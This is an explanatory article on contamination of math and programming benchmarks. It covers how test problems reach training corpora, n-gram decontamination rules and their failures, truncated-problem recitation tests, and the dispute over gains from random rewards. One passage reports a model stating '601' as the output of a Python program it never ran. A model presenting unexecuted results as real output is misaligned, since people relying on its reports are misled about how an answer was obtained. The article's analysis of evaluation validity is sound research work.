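# Contamination of math and coding problem sets whose answers can be checked by working them out

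## Checking an answer by working it out, and why earlier exposure matters

A language model is a computer program that learns to predict how a text continues from a very large body of text, called its training corpus. Most of the corpus goes into one long first pass, called pretraining. Developers may then fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a smaller, chosen set of examples. Researchers use benchmarks to measure what the trained model can do. A benchmark is a fixed set of problems with an answer key or tests, and the score is usually the share of problems the model gets right.

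Contamination is the presence of benchmark problems, their solutions or close equivalents in the training corpus. Researchers worry that a model may score well because it has already seen the material, like a student who has seen a leaked exam paper. This concern applies to every kind of benchmark, but mathematics and programming are a special case because anyone with enough skill and patience can check the answers without trusting a source.

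### Looking up and working out

The claim that the mathematician Emmy Noether was born in 1882 is lookup-checkable. A reader who doubts it has to find a trustworthy source, such as an encyclopedia or a birth register, because they can't work out the year by reasoning.

The claim that 360 has 24 divisors is derivation-checkable, which means a person can confirm it by working it out or, if a claim is about a computer program, by running a test. Since 360 = 2³ × 3² × 5, every divisor is a product of zero to three 2s, zero to two 3s, and zero or one 5. That makes 4 × 3 × 2 = 24 combinations, and each gives a different divisor. A reader who doubts the argument can go through the numbers from 1 to 360 and count those that divide 360.

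Some claims fall between those people work out and those they look up. Bertrand's postulate states that for every whole number n above 1, there is a prime between n and 2n. The case n = 10 is easy to check, since 11 is prime. A patient undergraduate can follow the general proof, but nearly everyone who uses the theorem looks it up and cites it instead. School problems can also combine reasoning with a known fact, though to a lesser degree. A word problem about weekly wages may need only arithmetic and the fact that a week has seven days.

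The distinction matters to people who want to judge a model on claims they cannot check. Someone who asks a model about an unfamiliar legal system, for example, can look at its record on claims with known answers and decide from that how far to trust it. Lookup-checkable claims are a doubtful sample for this purpose, since a correct birth year may show only that the corpus contained it. Derivation-checkable problems seem to provide better evidence of reasoning, because their answers can be worked out, but a model may have memorized those answers too. Whether it has is the central question, and the definition does not settle it, because "derivation-checkable" describes only how a person can confirm an answer. Asked how many divisors 360 has, a model might factor the number, or it might reproduce a sentence from one of the many web pages that give the answer.

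### The problem sets and their grading

Most of the evidence on this question comes from about ten public problem sets, and their grading matters as much as their content.

GSM8K is the easiest of the math sets. *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) presents its 8,500 grade-school word problems, which were written by people and include a test set of about 1,000. In one problem, Beth bakes four batches of two dozen cookies and shares them equally among 16 people (96 cookies, so 6 each). Each problem takes two to eight steps of elementary arithmetic, and the grader checks only the final number.

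MATH, a harder set, was introduced by Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2021) in *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset*. It has 12,500 problems from high-school competitions, 7,500 for training and 5,000 for testing, each with a full written solution. A computer science doctoral student who does not like mathematics solved 40% of a sample of 20 problems, and a three-time gold medalist of the International Mathematical Olympiad solved 90%. The model has to put its final answer in a marked box, and a script compares that answer with the key, treating equivalent forms such as 0.5 and 1/2 as the same. MATH-500 is a random subset of 500 test problems. It comes from Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, who moved the other 4,500 test problems into their own training data because they needed more training problems.

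Two yearly contests supply newer problems. The American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) has 15 questions, and every answer is an integer from 0 to 999. The Mathematical Association of America sets two versions a year, which gives 30 problems. HMMT is a high-school tournament with a November round at Harvard and a February round at MIT. Its answers may be fractions, roots or lists, so they are harder to grade automatically. *MathArena* (Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) runs models on both contests soon after they take place. It converts the model's answer and the official one into algebraic expressions and tests whether the two are equal.

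Programming benchmarks use tests instead of an answer key. The grader runs the model's program on chosen inputs and checks the output. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) introduced HumanEval, a set of 164 handwritten problems. Each problem gives the opening line of a Python function and a description of what the function should do, and there are 7.7 tests per problem on average. *Program Synthesis with Large Language Models* (Austin, Odena and colleagues, 2021) introduced MBPP (Mostly Basic Programming Problems), a set of 974 short Python tasks commissioned from crowd workers, with three tests each. The workers could use the internet, and some of their tasks are mixed cases because they require the definition of a particular named sequence of integers, which a programmer has to know or look up before working out the answer.

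Codeforces runs programming contests and checks each submitted program against hidden tests. *LiveCodeBench* (Jain, Han and colleagues, 2024) collects problems from Codeforces and two similar sites, LeetCode and AtCoder. It labels each problem with its contest date and grades the model's program with about 17 hidden tests per problem. The original set had 511 problems. The sixth release has 1,055, published between May 2023 and April 2025, and *USA* (2026), a paper on training language agents, uses it as a test.

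SWE-bench Verified, the set closest to a programmer's daily work, consists of 500 issues (bug reports and requests for changes) from 12 open-source Python projects on GitHub, a code-hosting site. The model receives the text of an issue and the code as it stood before the fix, and must write a change that passes all the hidden tests. Some of these tests fail without a fix, and others check that nothing else has broken. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), the tests for one task import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that does not appear in the issue. A model cannot reliably work out that name from the issue, but it can supply it if it knows the original fix. OpenAI audited 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently and found that 35.5% had tests that enforce implementation details of this sort. Such tasks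 partly test recall, although their answers appear to be ones a model can work out. OpenAI has stopped reporting scores on the set, and the independent research group Epoch AI now labels it "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

Each of these graders compares an output with a stored answer or runs a stored set of tests, without working the problem out, so a recalled answer gets the same score as a derived one. For AIME, a model would only have to recall an integer of at most three digits.

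### How problems and solutions reach a training corpus

Competition problems remain public long after the competition. Hendrycks and colleagues note that many of the problems in MATH can be collected from a contest archive at Art of Problem Solving (AoPS), a website for students of competition mathematics. AoPS also has a wiki where users post contest problems with solutions, including problems from AIME and the International Mathematical Olympiad. The wiki overlaps with MATH enough that researchers who collected problems from it for *BRIGHT* (2024), a benchmark for search systems, had to match each one against MATH, partly by hand, to avoid counting the same problem twice. Many problems also have more than one solution online. The dataset behind *Assessing the Creativity of LLMs in Proposing Novel Solutions to Mathematical Problems* (2024) contains 6,469 contest problems from AoPS and 14,223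 solutions, an average of more than two per problem. HMMT posts solutions after its February tournament, and its guide for entrants, *November vs. February*, refers them to an archive of past problems. A corpus that contains an old contest problem is therefore likely to contain a worked solution too, perhaps several in different words.

Solutions to programming problems also spread online. Contest sites commonly publish editorials that explain the intended solution, and contestants post their own programs. Chen and colleagues trained Codex, their code-writing model, on public files from GitHub, where they knew of more than ten repositories with solutions to Codeforces problems, so they wrote the HumanEval problems by hand. This worked for Codex, whose training files dated from May 2020. But they then released HumanEval on GitHub, so a model whose developer collected GitHub files later may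 have been trained on the problems. The solutions to SWE-bench Verified tasks were public before the benchmark existed, because every task comes from an issue that a project had already resolved. OpenAI notes that many model developers train on those projects.

*LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (Al-Lawati, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes how new benchmarks spread quickly across repositories, discussion forums and derived datasets, which makes them hard to keep out of the next training corpus. For example, the training data that Lightman and colleagues published as PRM800K includes the 4,500 test problems they had taken from MATH, along with model-written solutions that people had marked step by step. They documented this openly, but a developer who fine-tunes on PRM800K and then reports a score on the full MATH test set has trained on material from 90% of the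 test.

Language models now write a good deal of training text as well. *TinyGSM* (2023) describes giving a model one grade-school problem and asking for ten similar ones, each with a complete Python program that solves it. This is an ordinary way to get more training material, but if the original is a test problem, or an unrecognized copy of one, the method produces reworded versions that a search for identical text may miss. Al-Lawati and colleagues add distillation, in which one model is trained on the outputs of another, so problems that the older model was exposed to can pass to the newer one. Reddy and Karmakar (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, also list the deliberate use of benchmark items to climb a leaderboard.

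Developers try to filter test problems out of their training data. Lightman and colleagues searched their mathematical training text for problems from the MATH dataset and removed those they found, but they give no strong guarantee that they caught them all, because people post rephrased versions online that are hard to detect.

### Exposure, memorization and inflated scores

Discussions of contamination often conflate exposure, memorization and score inflation. Exposure means that the model's training included a given problem or an equivalent of it, whatever effect this had. Memorization means that the model can reproduce a specific problem, answer or solution from training. Score inflation is the difference between the model's benchmark score and the score that a hypothetical version of it, never exposed to the benchmark, would have received.

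A model can be exposed to a problem without memorizing it, since it may process the page once among billions of others and retain nothing usable. Lightman and colleagues thought it likely that some MATH test problems were in the pretraining data of their models, which they built on GPT-4, but they saw no clear signs of memorization when they read the solutions. They also mention problems that the model solved in only a few percent of its attempts, and take the low rate as a sign that it had not encountered them. That inference seems too strong, because a low success rate is good evidence that the model cannot reproduce the answer on demand, but much weaker evidence about what was in the corpus. Lightman and colleagues are more careful in their general conclusion, where they acknowledge that a reader could miss subtle memorization and that some contamination may have raised their scores slightly.

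Memorization can also occur without inflating a score. Suppose a model can recite the problem about Beth's cookies word for word, along with the answer 6. If it also solves practically every new problem of that kind, it would have answered this one correctly anyway. This is realistic for strong models. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) reports that by May 2026 the leading models had saturated the easier final-answer contests, meaning they scored so close to full marks that the contests no longer separated them. If one of those models recites an easy AIME problem from ten years ago, it has memorized the problem, but this can have raised its score only slightly.

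Balunovic and colleagues searched for earlier versions of new contest problems and found that 8 of the 30 AIME 2025 problems and one HMMT problem had already appeared online in similar form. Models could have been trained on these earlier versions even though the contests were new. The affected problems were mostly easy, and Balunovic and colleagues judged that they did not affect the overall results.

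Exposure to a problem can inflate a model's score even if the model cannot recite the answer. OpenAI compares exposed models to students who have seen the questions and answers before a test. They may not have memorized the answers, but they will still do better than students who have not seen them. One of OpenAI's examples is a SWE-bench Verified task from Django, a widely used web framework. The hidden tests require a parameter called `edit_only` that the task description does not explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2 mentioned in its written reasoning that Django had perhaps added such a parameter around version 4.1 or 4.2. It could have learned this from release notes alone, without any memory of the fix. A single transcript cannot show how much exposure raises scores on average, but it does show one way exposure can help that a test for recited answers would miss.

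A short formula connects these claims. Let c be the share of benchmark problems that are familiar to the model, in the sense that it met them in training. Let a_f be its accuracy on the familiar problems and a_u its accuracy on the unfamiliar ones. The score is the weighted average of the two:

score = c × a_f + (1 − c) × a_u = a_u + c × (a_f − a_u)

If the familiar and unfamiliar problems are equally hard, a_u is what the model would have scored on the whole benchmark without exposure, and the inflation is c × (a_f − a_u). For example, if half the problems are familiar (c = 0.5) and the model's accuracy is 90% on those and 60% on the rest, its score is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.75. Without exposure it would have scored 0.60, so the inflation is 15 percentage points. A rival model with no familiar problems and an accuracy of 70% would rank lower, despite being more accurate on problems that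 are unfamiliar to both models.

A score is substantially inflated only if a sizable share of the problems is familiar and the model is more accurate on those problems. If c is 0.05 and the gap is still 30 points, the score rises by only 1.5 points. If every problem is familiar but familiarity makes no difference to accuracy, the score does not rise. Since a_f cannot exceed 1, inflation is at most c × (1 − a_u). A model that solves 97% of unfamiliar problems can therefore gain at most three points, however much of the benchmark was in its corpus.

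The estimate of inflation depends heavily on the assumption of equal difficulty. If the familiar half of the benchmark consists of easier problems, which the model would have solved 80% of the time without any exposure, the overall score would have been 0.70 without exposure instead of 0.75. True inflation is then 5 points, and the other 10 of the apparent 15 come from the difference in difficulty. If the familiar problems are harder than the rest, assuming equal difficulty underestimates inflation. With an unexposed accuracy of 50% on them, the overall score would have been 0.55, so true inflation is 20 points. The AIME problems with earlier versions online were mostly easy, which suggests that a raw gap between familiar and unfamiliar problems may tend to overstate inflation, though eight problems from one contest are weak evidence for a general rule.

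## Searching the training text for copies of test problems

To apply the formula for score inflation, researchers need to know which benchmark problems were in a model's training data. The most direct way to find out is to search that data for them. Researchers usually look for shared n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words or tokens. A token is the unit of text a model processes, usually a word or part of one.

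### How the search works

1. The program normalizes both texts. It typically converts capitals to lower case and evens out the spacing, so that a difference in formatting does not hide a match.
2. It cuts the test problem into overlapping runs. A problem of L words has L − n + 1 runs of n words, because each run starts one word after the previous one.
3. It looks for each run in the corpus. The corpus is far larger than the benchmark, so programs usually index the benchmark's runs and then read through the corpus once.
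4. It flags the problem if enough of its runs turn up. Under the simplest rule, one is enough.
5. The developer removes the matching text before training. If the model is already trained, the developer can instead rescore it on the problems without a flag.

Developers disagree about how long a run should be and how many matches should count. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, collected the rules behind nine model releases and found n-gram lengths from 10 to 20. The first four rows of the table come from their survey. The others come from three developers' own reports: *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), *Jais 3* (2026), on a model for Arabic, and *daVinci-Prover* (2026), on a model for writing computer-checked proofs.

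| Model | Year | What counts as a match |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2020 | a shared run of 13 words |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | a shared run of 50 characters |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2025 | overlap in 10-grams |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2025 | overlap in 20-grams, plus exact and substring matching |
| Beam | 2026 | at least 30% of the problem's distinct 13-token runs in one document |
| Jais 3 | 2026 | a weighted overlap of at least 0.8, based on 8-token runs |
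| daVinci-Prover | 2026 | the complete problem statement, if it has at least 12 content tokens |

OpenAI replaced GPT-3 and GPT-4 long ago, and the rules it used for them do not show what it does now. Spiesberger and colleagues note that newer releases either do not mention a procedure or refer readers to an older release. The 13-gram remained in use after GPT-3, however. Beam's developers chose it after comparing how many copies different settings caught and how many false alarms they raised.

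Beam's rule also deals with long documents. If a 5,000-word web page contains a 20-word test problem, the problem's eight 13-grams make up less than 0.2% of the page's 13-grams, so comparing the two whole texts would show almost no resemblance. Beam's developers instead calculate the share of the problem's 13-grams that appear in the page, which here is 100%.

A run of tokens can contain far fewer words than tokens, depending on the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. The Jais 3 developers count tokens with their own model's tokenizer, which produces 1.86 tokens per Arabic word, so eight tokens cover about four words. Another tokenizer they considered produces 4.17 tokens per Arabic word, so the same eight-token rule would have matched on fewer than two words.

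### One changed word

The following problem has 20 words, counting each number as a word:

*A farmer collects 60 eggs and packs them into small cartons that hold 12 each. How many cartons are full?*

The answer is 5. The problem has 20 words, so it contains 20 − 13 + 1 = 8 runs of 13 words. The first covers words 1 to 13 ("a farmer collects" up to "that hold") and the last covers words 8 to 20 ("them into small" up to "are full"). The tenth word, "small", is in all eight. If someone posts the problem online with "little" in place of "small", the posted version shares no 13-gram with the original, so a 13-gram filter will leave it in the corpus even though it is the same problem with the same answer.

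Suppose someone keeps "small" but changes 60 eggs to 72. The number is the fourth word, so the change breaks only the four runs that start at words 1 to 4, and the other four still match. A rule that requires one shared 13-gram would flag this version, and so would Beam's 30% rule if each word were one token. But the answer is now 6, so having memorized "5" would not help a model.

A search for shorter runs of words is harder to evade. The egg problem has thirteen 8-grams, and five of them still match after "small" is changed to "little". Longer problems are also harder to disguise, because breaking every match requires changing at least one word in every stretch of n words. For a problem of L words, that takes L/n changes, rounded down. *CHIMERA* (Zhu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) gives the average length of a training problem as 45 words in GSM8K and 33 in MATH, so three and two well-placed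 changes, respectively, are enough to avoid a match in a 13-gram search. Rewording a whole problem usually changes more words than that. None of the published rules and standard methods that Spiesberger and colleagues tested removed more than 6.5% of the reworded duplicates they had found.

Matching strings of text misses paraphrases and translations, so some developers also compare meaning. According to *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), NVIDIA's developers checked the data for the later stages of training against 30 benchmarks. They selected possible matches by similarity and had a language model judge each one.

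### False alarms

Searching for shorter runs catches more copies but also produces more coincidental matches. In *SRPO*, Liu, Shi and colleagues (2026) further trained Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model, to improve its reasoning. They then searched their training set, OpenThoughts-3, for 8-token runs from their test problems. They flagged three of the 500 problems in MATH-500 and none in GSM8K or AIME 2024. When they read the three matches, they found only stock phrases such as "find the value of x such that", which appear in many unrelated problems.

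The model scored 81.2% on MATH-500 with the three problems and 81.0% without them. Removing three of the 500 problems can change a score of 81% by at most about half a point, whatever the model has memorized, so this comparison could not have revealed much.

The search also covered only the data that Liu and colleagues used for fine-tuning. Qwen3-8B had already been pretrained on a corpus that outsiders cannot inspect, and the MATH problems had been public for years by then. Finding no real copies in OpenThoughts-3 therefore does not show whether the pretraining corpus contained the problems. Liu and colleagues go too far when they call another of their test sets, 1,200 competition problems with no matches, a contamination-free reference point, because they have shown only that their fine-tuning did not add word-for-word copies.

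Other developers have had the same difficulty with stock text. Verses from the Quran, sayings of the Prophet and standard instructions appear both in Arabic benchmarks and in thousands of ordinary documents. The most frequent item matched 11,485 documents in the Jais 3 data, even though the search gives rare runs more weight than common ones. The daVinci-Prover developers avoid such matches by requiring the complete problem statement to match and ignoring very short statements. However, their rule would also miss the egg problem with "little" in it.

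*What Should We Remove?* (Xin, 2026) measured how often such rules are right on 16 public collections of math problems for reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which a model attempts problems and receives a reward for correct answers. Two reviewers compared sampled training problems with the benchmark problems they resembled, without knowing which pairs each rule had flagged. They counted a reworded problem as a copy, but not one with different numbers and a different answer, like the version with 72 eggs.

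Exact matching raised no false alarms but found only 7% of the copies that the reviewers confirmed. A broader rule also flagged training problems that contained at least half of a test problem's 13-grams or had very similar wording overall. It found 30% of the copies, and 70% of its flags were correct. Those figures come from three collections that Xin had set aside for a final test. In the rest of the sample, only 18% of the broader rule's flags were correct. The rule may also have found less than 30% of all copies, because the reviewers saw only pairs that an automatic search had picked out as similar.

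The number of flagged problems is therefore a poor estimate of c, the share of the benchmark that is familiar to the model. Stock phrases and changed numbers can make it too high, reworded copies can make it too low, and the balance between these errors differs from one collection to the next.

### Rescoring without the flagged problems

When a search finds copies, developers often rescore the model on only the problems it did not flag, the "clean" subset. If the score hardly changes, they conclude that contamination did not matter much.

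Yang, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *IronLLM*, followed this approach for a small model that the carmaker Xpeng built to run inside cars and robots. They searched the pretraining corpus for shared 5-grams, giving rare ones more weight, and compared the wording of both questions and answers. They searched the fine-tuning data for problems with a similar meaning. After they dropped every flagged problem, the model's GSM8K score fell from 78.6% to 76.9%, while its MBPP score rose from 45.0% to 47.3%. Scores on six other benchmarks changed by one point or less. Yang and colleagues conclude that contamination had limited impact on their results.

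The small changes are weaker evidence than they seem. The difference between the full score and the clean score is c × (a_f − a_u), where c is now the share of flagged problems, a_f the accuracy on them and a_u the accuracy on the rest. For GSM8K this product is 1.7 points, but Yang and colleagues do not report c. If they flagged 10% of the problems, the model must have solved about 94% of those, against 77% of the rest, which would suggest that exposure helped a great deal on the flagged problems. If they flagged half, the model solved about 80% of them, and exposure may have made almost no difference. (They must have flagged at least 7%, since a_f cannot exceed 100%.)

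A difference in difficulty can distort this comparison too. On MBPP, the model did worse on the flagged problems than on the rest. Exposure to a problem is unlikely to make a model worse at it, so the flagged problems were probably harder. If difficulty can shift the MBPP score by 2.3 points, it could account for the whole 1.7-point drop on GSM8K, or hide a larger effect of exposure.

Reworded copies are a more serious problem for this method, because they can leave the "clean" subset almost as contaminated as the full set. In the earlier example, half the problems were familiar, and exposure raised the model's accuracy on them from 60% to 90% and its overall score from 60% to 75%. Suppose a tenth of the familiar problems (5% of the benchmark) have word-for-word copies in the corpus, and the rest have reworded copies, which raise accuracy just as much but which the search misses. Removing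 the problems with word-for-word copies leaves 95 of every 100, and 45 of those 95 have reworded copies. The clean score is (45 × 0.9 + 50 × 0.6) / 95, or about 74%. This is less than one point below the full score, even though exposure added 15 points.

Yang and colleagues searched their fine-tuning data by meaning, which gives better protection there. But they searched the pretraining corpus of about 6.2 trillion tokens only for shared wording, so a problem with a reworded copy in that corpus could easily have counted as clean. A small drop in score on the clean subset therefore does not rule out substantial inflation, though a large drop would have been a reason for concern.

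Removing the matching text and training the model again gives a better comparison, because the test problems stay the same and differences in difficulty cannot cause the change. *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026) used this approach to check a method for selecting training text that had beaten random selection by 4.13 points. The researchers removed every row of their corpus that shared a 13-gram with a benchmark, 0.13% of 630 million rows, and trained a small model from scratch. The method still beat random selection by 3.40 points.

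The experiment shows that most of the advantage did not depend on word-for-word copies. They go further and conclude that contamination cannot explain the advantage, because a model cannot have memorized test items that do not overlap with its training text. That is too strong, since reworded copies without a shared 13-gram would have stayed in the corpus. Few developers will repeat the experiment with a large model, because a second training run is expensive.

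### ZebraLogic puzzles in the Olmo 3 data

Even word-for-word copies can get through. Olmo 3 is a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, which publishes its training data. Spiesberger and colleagues searched the training data of one of these models, Olmo 3 Instruct, covering a 1% sample of the pretraining text and all of the data from the later stages. One of the benchmarks they looked for was ZebraLogic, a set of 1,000 puzzles in which the solver fills in a grid from clues, such as who lives in which house and keeps which pet. A person can check an answer against the clues.

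The reinforcement-learning data contained at least 49.5% of the ZebraLogic test set word for word, including the solutions. Among puzzles with a grid of 4×4 or larger, the share was at least 70%. The Olmo developers had reported ZebraLogic scores for the model and had a decontamination procedure based on 13-grams. They have since corrected the error.

A 13-gram search would easily catch a complete puzzle, so the matching rule was probably not the problem. *How Much Is Left Matters* (2026), a study of contamination tests, reports that the Olmo developers decontaminated only part of their training data, which may be why the search missed the puzzles. A published matching rule therefore offers little assurance unless the developer also states which data it searched and which benchmarks it checked for.

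It is less clear how much the copies raised the score. The model solved 18% of the puzzles after fine-tuning on example answers and 28.4% after further training on preferred and rejected answers. Spiesberger and colleagues found no copies of the puzzles in the data for that second stage, so they attribute the rise to better reasoning in general. The score rose to 32.9% after reinforcement learning, and they think direct training on the puzzles is the likely reason. But the second stage produced a gain more than twice as large with no copies found in its data, so reinforcement learning might also have produced its gain without copies.

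The final score also limits how much the model can have memorized. It solved 32.9% of the puzzles, and at least 49.5% were in its training data. Even if every puzzle it solved was a copied one, it failed on at least a third of the copied puzzles.

### Who can run the search

Spiesberger and colleagues could find the puzzles only because the Allen Institute publishes its data. They warn against concluding that Olmo 3 is unusually contaminated, a conclusion that would punish a developer for being open. Most developers publish no training corpus, so outsiders have to trust whatever search results the developers report, if they report any.

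Published data can be hard to search as well. *How Much Is Left Matters* had no searchable index of the Olmo 3 corpus, so it used the corpus of the earlier OLMo 2 as a stand-in. Outsiders can search public collections of training problems, as Xin did, but they usually cannot tell which of them went into a closed model. For such models they have to use tests that need no corpus, such as giving the model the first part of a problem and checking whether it can recite the rest.

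## Testing whether a model can recite a problem or its solution

Anyone who can send prompts to a model can test it for recitation, even if the developer keeps the training corpus secret.

### Completing a truncated problem

One AIME 2024 problem asks for the number of triples of nonnegative integers (a, b, c) that satisfy a + b + c = 300 and a second equation, which sets a sum of six products equal to 6,000,000. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, only the problem's opening words, up to "satisfying". The model produced both equations exactly as they appeared in the contest, then gave the correct answer, 601.

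Mathematical skill does not explain the completion, because a good solver can derive 601 from the two equations but can't derive the equations from the problem's opening words. Chance is unlikely to explain it either. Suppose a model that never saw a problem can still guess each next word 70% of the time, because mathematical prose is fairly predictable. A typical MATH problem has about 33 words, so the last 40% is about 13 words. The model would get all 13 right about 1% of the time (0.7¹³).

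Wu and colleagues showed models the first 40%, 60% or 80% of each problem and counted a completion only if it matched the rest exactly. The table gives the share of problems that each of two similarly sized models completed. Llama3.1-8B comes from Meta, and the May 2025 version of LiveMathBench has 100 problems.

| Problem set | Model | 40% shown | 60% shown | 80% shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.2% | 54.6% | 65.8% |
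| MATH-500 | Llama3.1-8B | 0.6% | 3.8% | 17.8% |
| AIME 2024 | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 16.7% | 20.0% | 56.7% |
| AIME 2024 | Llama3.1-8B | 0% | 0% | 13.3% |
| AIME 2025 | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0% | 0% | 16.7% |
| AIME 2025 | Llama3.1-8B | 0% | 0% | 10.0% |
| LiveMathBench | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0% | 0% | 5.0% |
| LiveMathBench | Llama3.1-8B | 0% | 0% | 5.0% |

Given 60% of each problem's text, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest exactly for 273 of the 500 problems in MATH-500, and Llama3.1-8B did so for 19. Qwen completed none of the newer problems when given the same share of their text, although it should have completed some if it were merely better at predicting mathematical prose. Its training corpus therefore almost certainly contained a large part of MATH-500.

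The last column needs more care. Both models date from 2024, before the AIME 2025 contest, yet with 80% of the text Qwen completed five of the contest's 30 problems and Llama three, probably because many contest problems end in a stock phrase. AIME answers must be integers, so a problem about a fraction m/n in lowest terms often ends by asking for m + n, which a model can guess. Some AIME 2025 problems also had earlier versions online, so a few of these completions could still be recall. A completion rate therefore means little without a baseline from problems the model cannot have seen. At 80%, Qwen completed 17 of the AIME 2024 problems. If about five endings per contest are guessable, only the other 12 or so are evidence of recall. At 60% the baseline is zero, so each of the six completions there is stronger evidence.

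A second model is a less reliable baseline than new problems, because it may also have seen the test problems in training. When shown the first 60% of each problem, Llama completed 19 from MATH-500 and none of the newer ones, so it may have recalled some of the 19.

The test can also provide evidence of contamination when the pretraining corpus can't be searched. In *SRPO*, Liu and colleagues could not search the pretraining corpus of Qwen3-8B for copies of MATH-500. Wu and colleagues found that Qwen3-8B-Base, the pretrained model behind Qwen3-8B, could complete 32% of MATH-500 problems when given the first 60% of each, so the corpus very probably contained many of the problems.

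### Reciting the problem and recalling the answer

Wu and colleagues also checked how often a model reached the correct answer from a truncated problem. Given 60% of the text, Qwen2.5-Math-7B answered 53.6% of MATH-500 correctly, while Llama3.1-8B answered 2.4%. This contrast exaggerates the difference, because Llama3.1-8B solved only 1.6% of the problems even with the full text. Llama3.1-8B-Instruct, which Meta trained further to follow instructions, is a fairer comparison. It solved 43.6% of the full problems and 15.0% of the truncated ones, so correct answers to truncated problems are not that rare.

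A correct answer also does not show that the model memorized it. Once Qwen has recited the rest of a problem, it has the full text and can work out the answer. It solved 72.2% of MATH-500 when given the full text. If it recited 54.6% of the problems and solved 72.2% of those by reasoning, it would answer 0.546 × 0.722, or about 39%, correctly. It actually scored 14 points higher. Memorized solutions could explain the difference, but so could problems whose question is clear from the first 60% of the text, completions that differ from the original by a word, or a tendency to recite easier problems.

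Given 80% of the text of each AIME 2024 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed the text of 17 of the 30 but answered only four correctly, so it recited at least 13 problems that it got wrong. It also answered four correctly in each case when given 40%, 60% or all of the text. The totals do not show whether these were the same four problems. If they were, the model may have memorized their solutions and been unable to solve most of the others.

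The model's output on the triples problem is evidence that it recalled the answer. It wrote a Python program to search the possible triples, then gave "601" as the program's output, although the program was never run. There are 45,451 triples that add to 300, far too many to check without running the code, so the model either recalled the answer or found a shortcut that it did not write down.

### The dispute over random rewards

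Wu and colleagues ran these tests to explain an odd result from reinforcement learning. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards, and its MATH-500 score rose by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 points when they rewarded correct answers. Llama and OLMo models often gained nothing from random rewards. Wu and colleagues reproduced the rise with random rewards, and the score also rose when they rewarded answers that matched an incorrect answer key.

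Random rewards contain no information about which answers are right, so the model must already have had what it needed to score higher. Wu and colleagues think it had memorized answers and the training made it retrieve them. Shao and colleagues think the training amplified useful habits. Their main example is the Qwen2.5-Math models' habit of reasoning by writing code without running it, which is correlated with higher accuracy. Random and other uninformative rewards raised the habit's frequency from 65% to over 90%.

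Both groups trace the effect to a limit in the training algorithm on how far a round of updates can move a token's probability. In Wu and colleagues' example, the limit is 20% either way. With random rewards, upward and downward pushes cancel on average while the probability stays within the limits. Above the upper limit, only downward pushes count, and below the lower limit, only upward ones do. A token with a probability of 0.5 has limits of 0.4 and 0.6 and can cross either. For a token at 0.85, the upper limit is 1.02, which no probability can reach, so any net push is upward. The training therefore strengthens what the model was already very likely to write, which could be a memorized answer or a habit. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that this bias is too small to explain the gains, and that stronger models gain more because they produce fewer wrong answers for a random reward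 to reinforce.

Wu and colleagues built RandomCalculation to test whether a model recalls answers or works them out. A program generates its arithmetic problems from random numbers and operations, so no model released before the program ran can have memorized the answers. One five-step example is 18² / (34/8) + 89/4 − (49/9) × (56/4) + 62², which is about 3866.26. Wu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 700 such problems and tested it on 300 others. With rewards for accuracy, the model improved steadily and surpassed the best of 16 attempts by the original model. Random rewards made training unstable and gave no reliable gain, only a slight improvement on five-step problems that faded on ten-step ones. Inverting the correct rewards made performance collapse.

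They conclude from this that mathematical ability cannot explain the gains on MATH-500. That conclusion is too strong, because RandomCalculation differs from MATH-500 in more than its novelty. A habit that helps with competition problems may be useless for long decimal arithmetic, and writing code helps little with such sums if the code isn't run. The result is therefore also consistent with Shao and colleagues' explanation.

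Much of the original gain may also come from formatting. Chat models receive each message inside a template, a fixed set of markers and instructions, but Qwen2.5-Math-7B had no training on such templates. In Wu and colleagues' tests, it scored 50.6% on MATH-500 with the template and 72.2% without it. This 21.6-point difference is about as large as the gain from random rewards, and the trained model's final score was close to the untrained model's score without a template. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu make a related criticism, that the starting scores in *Spurious Rewards* and similar papers differ from those in official or standardized evaluations.

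A better test would use problems that the model cannot have memorized but for which it already has useful skills. Training with random rewards should raise scores on these problems if the gains come from the model's habits, but not if they come from memorized answers.

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), a different group, ran a similar test in *Mirage or Method?*, using problems from the KOR-Bench reasoning benchmark that require the solver to apply newly defined operations. Neither Qwen2.5-7B nor Llama-3.1-8B could complete any of the problems from a truncated version. Training with random rewards nevertheless raised Qwen's accuracy from 27.2% to 53.6%, and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's from 60.4% to 69.2%. It brought no real improvement on puzzles and ciphers, where both models were weak. Learning the expected answer format probably accounts for part of Qwen's gain, since rewarding the format alone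 added 10 points. Memorized answers are unlikely to explain the rest, though Qwen's failure to complete the problems does not completely rule them out.

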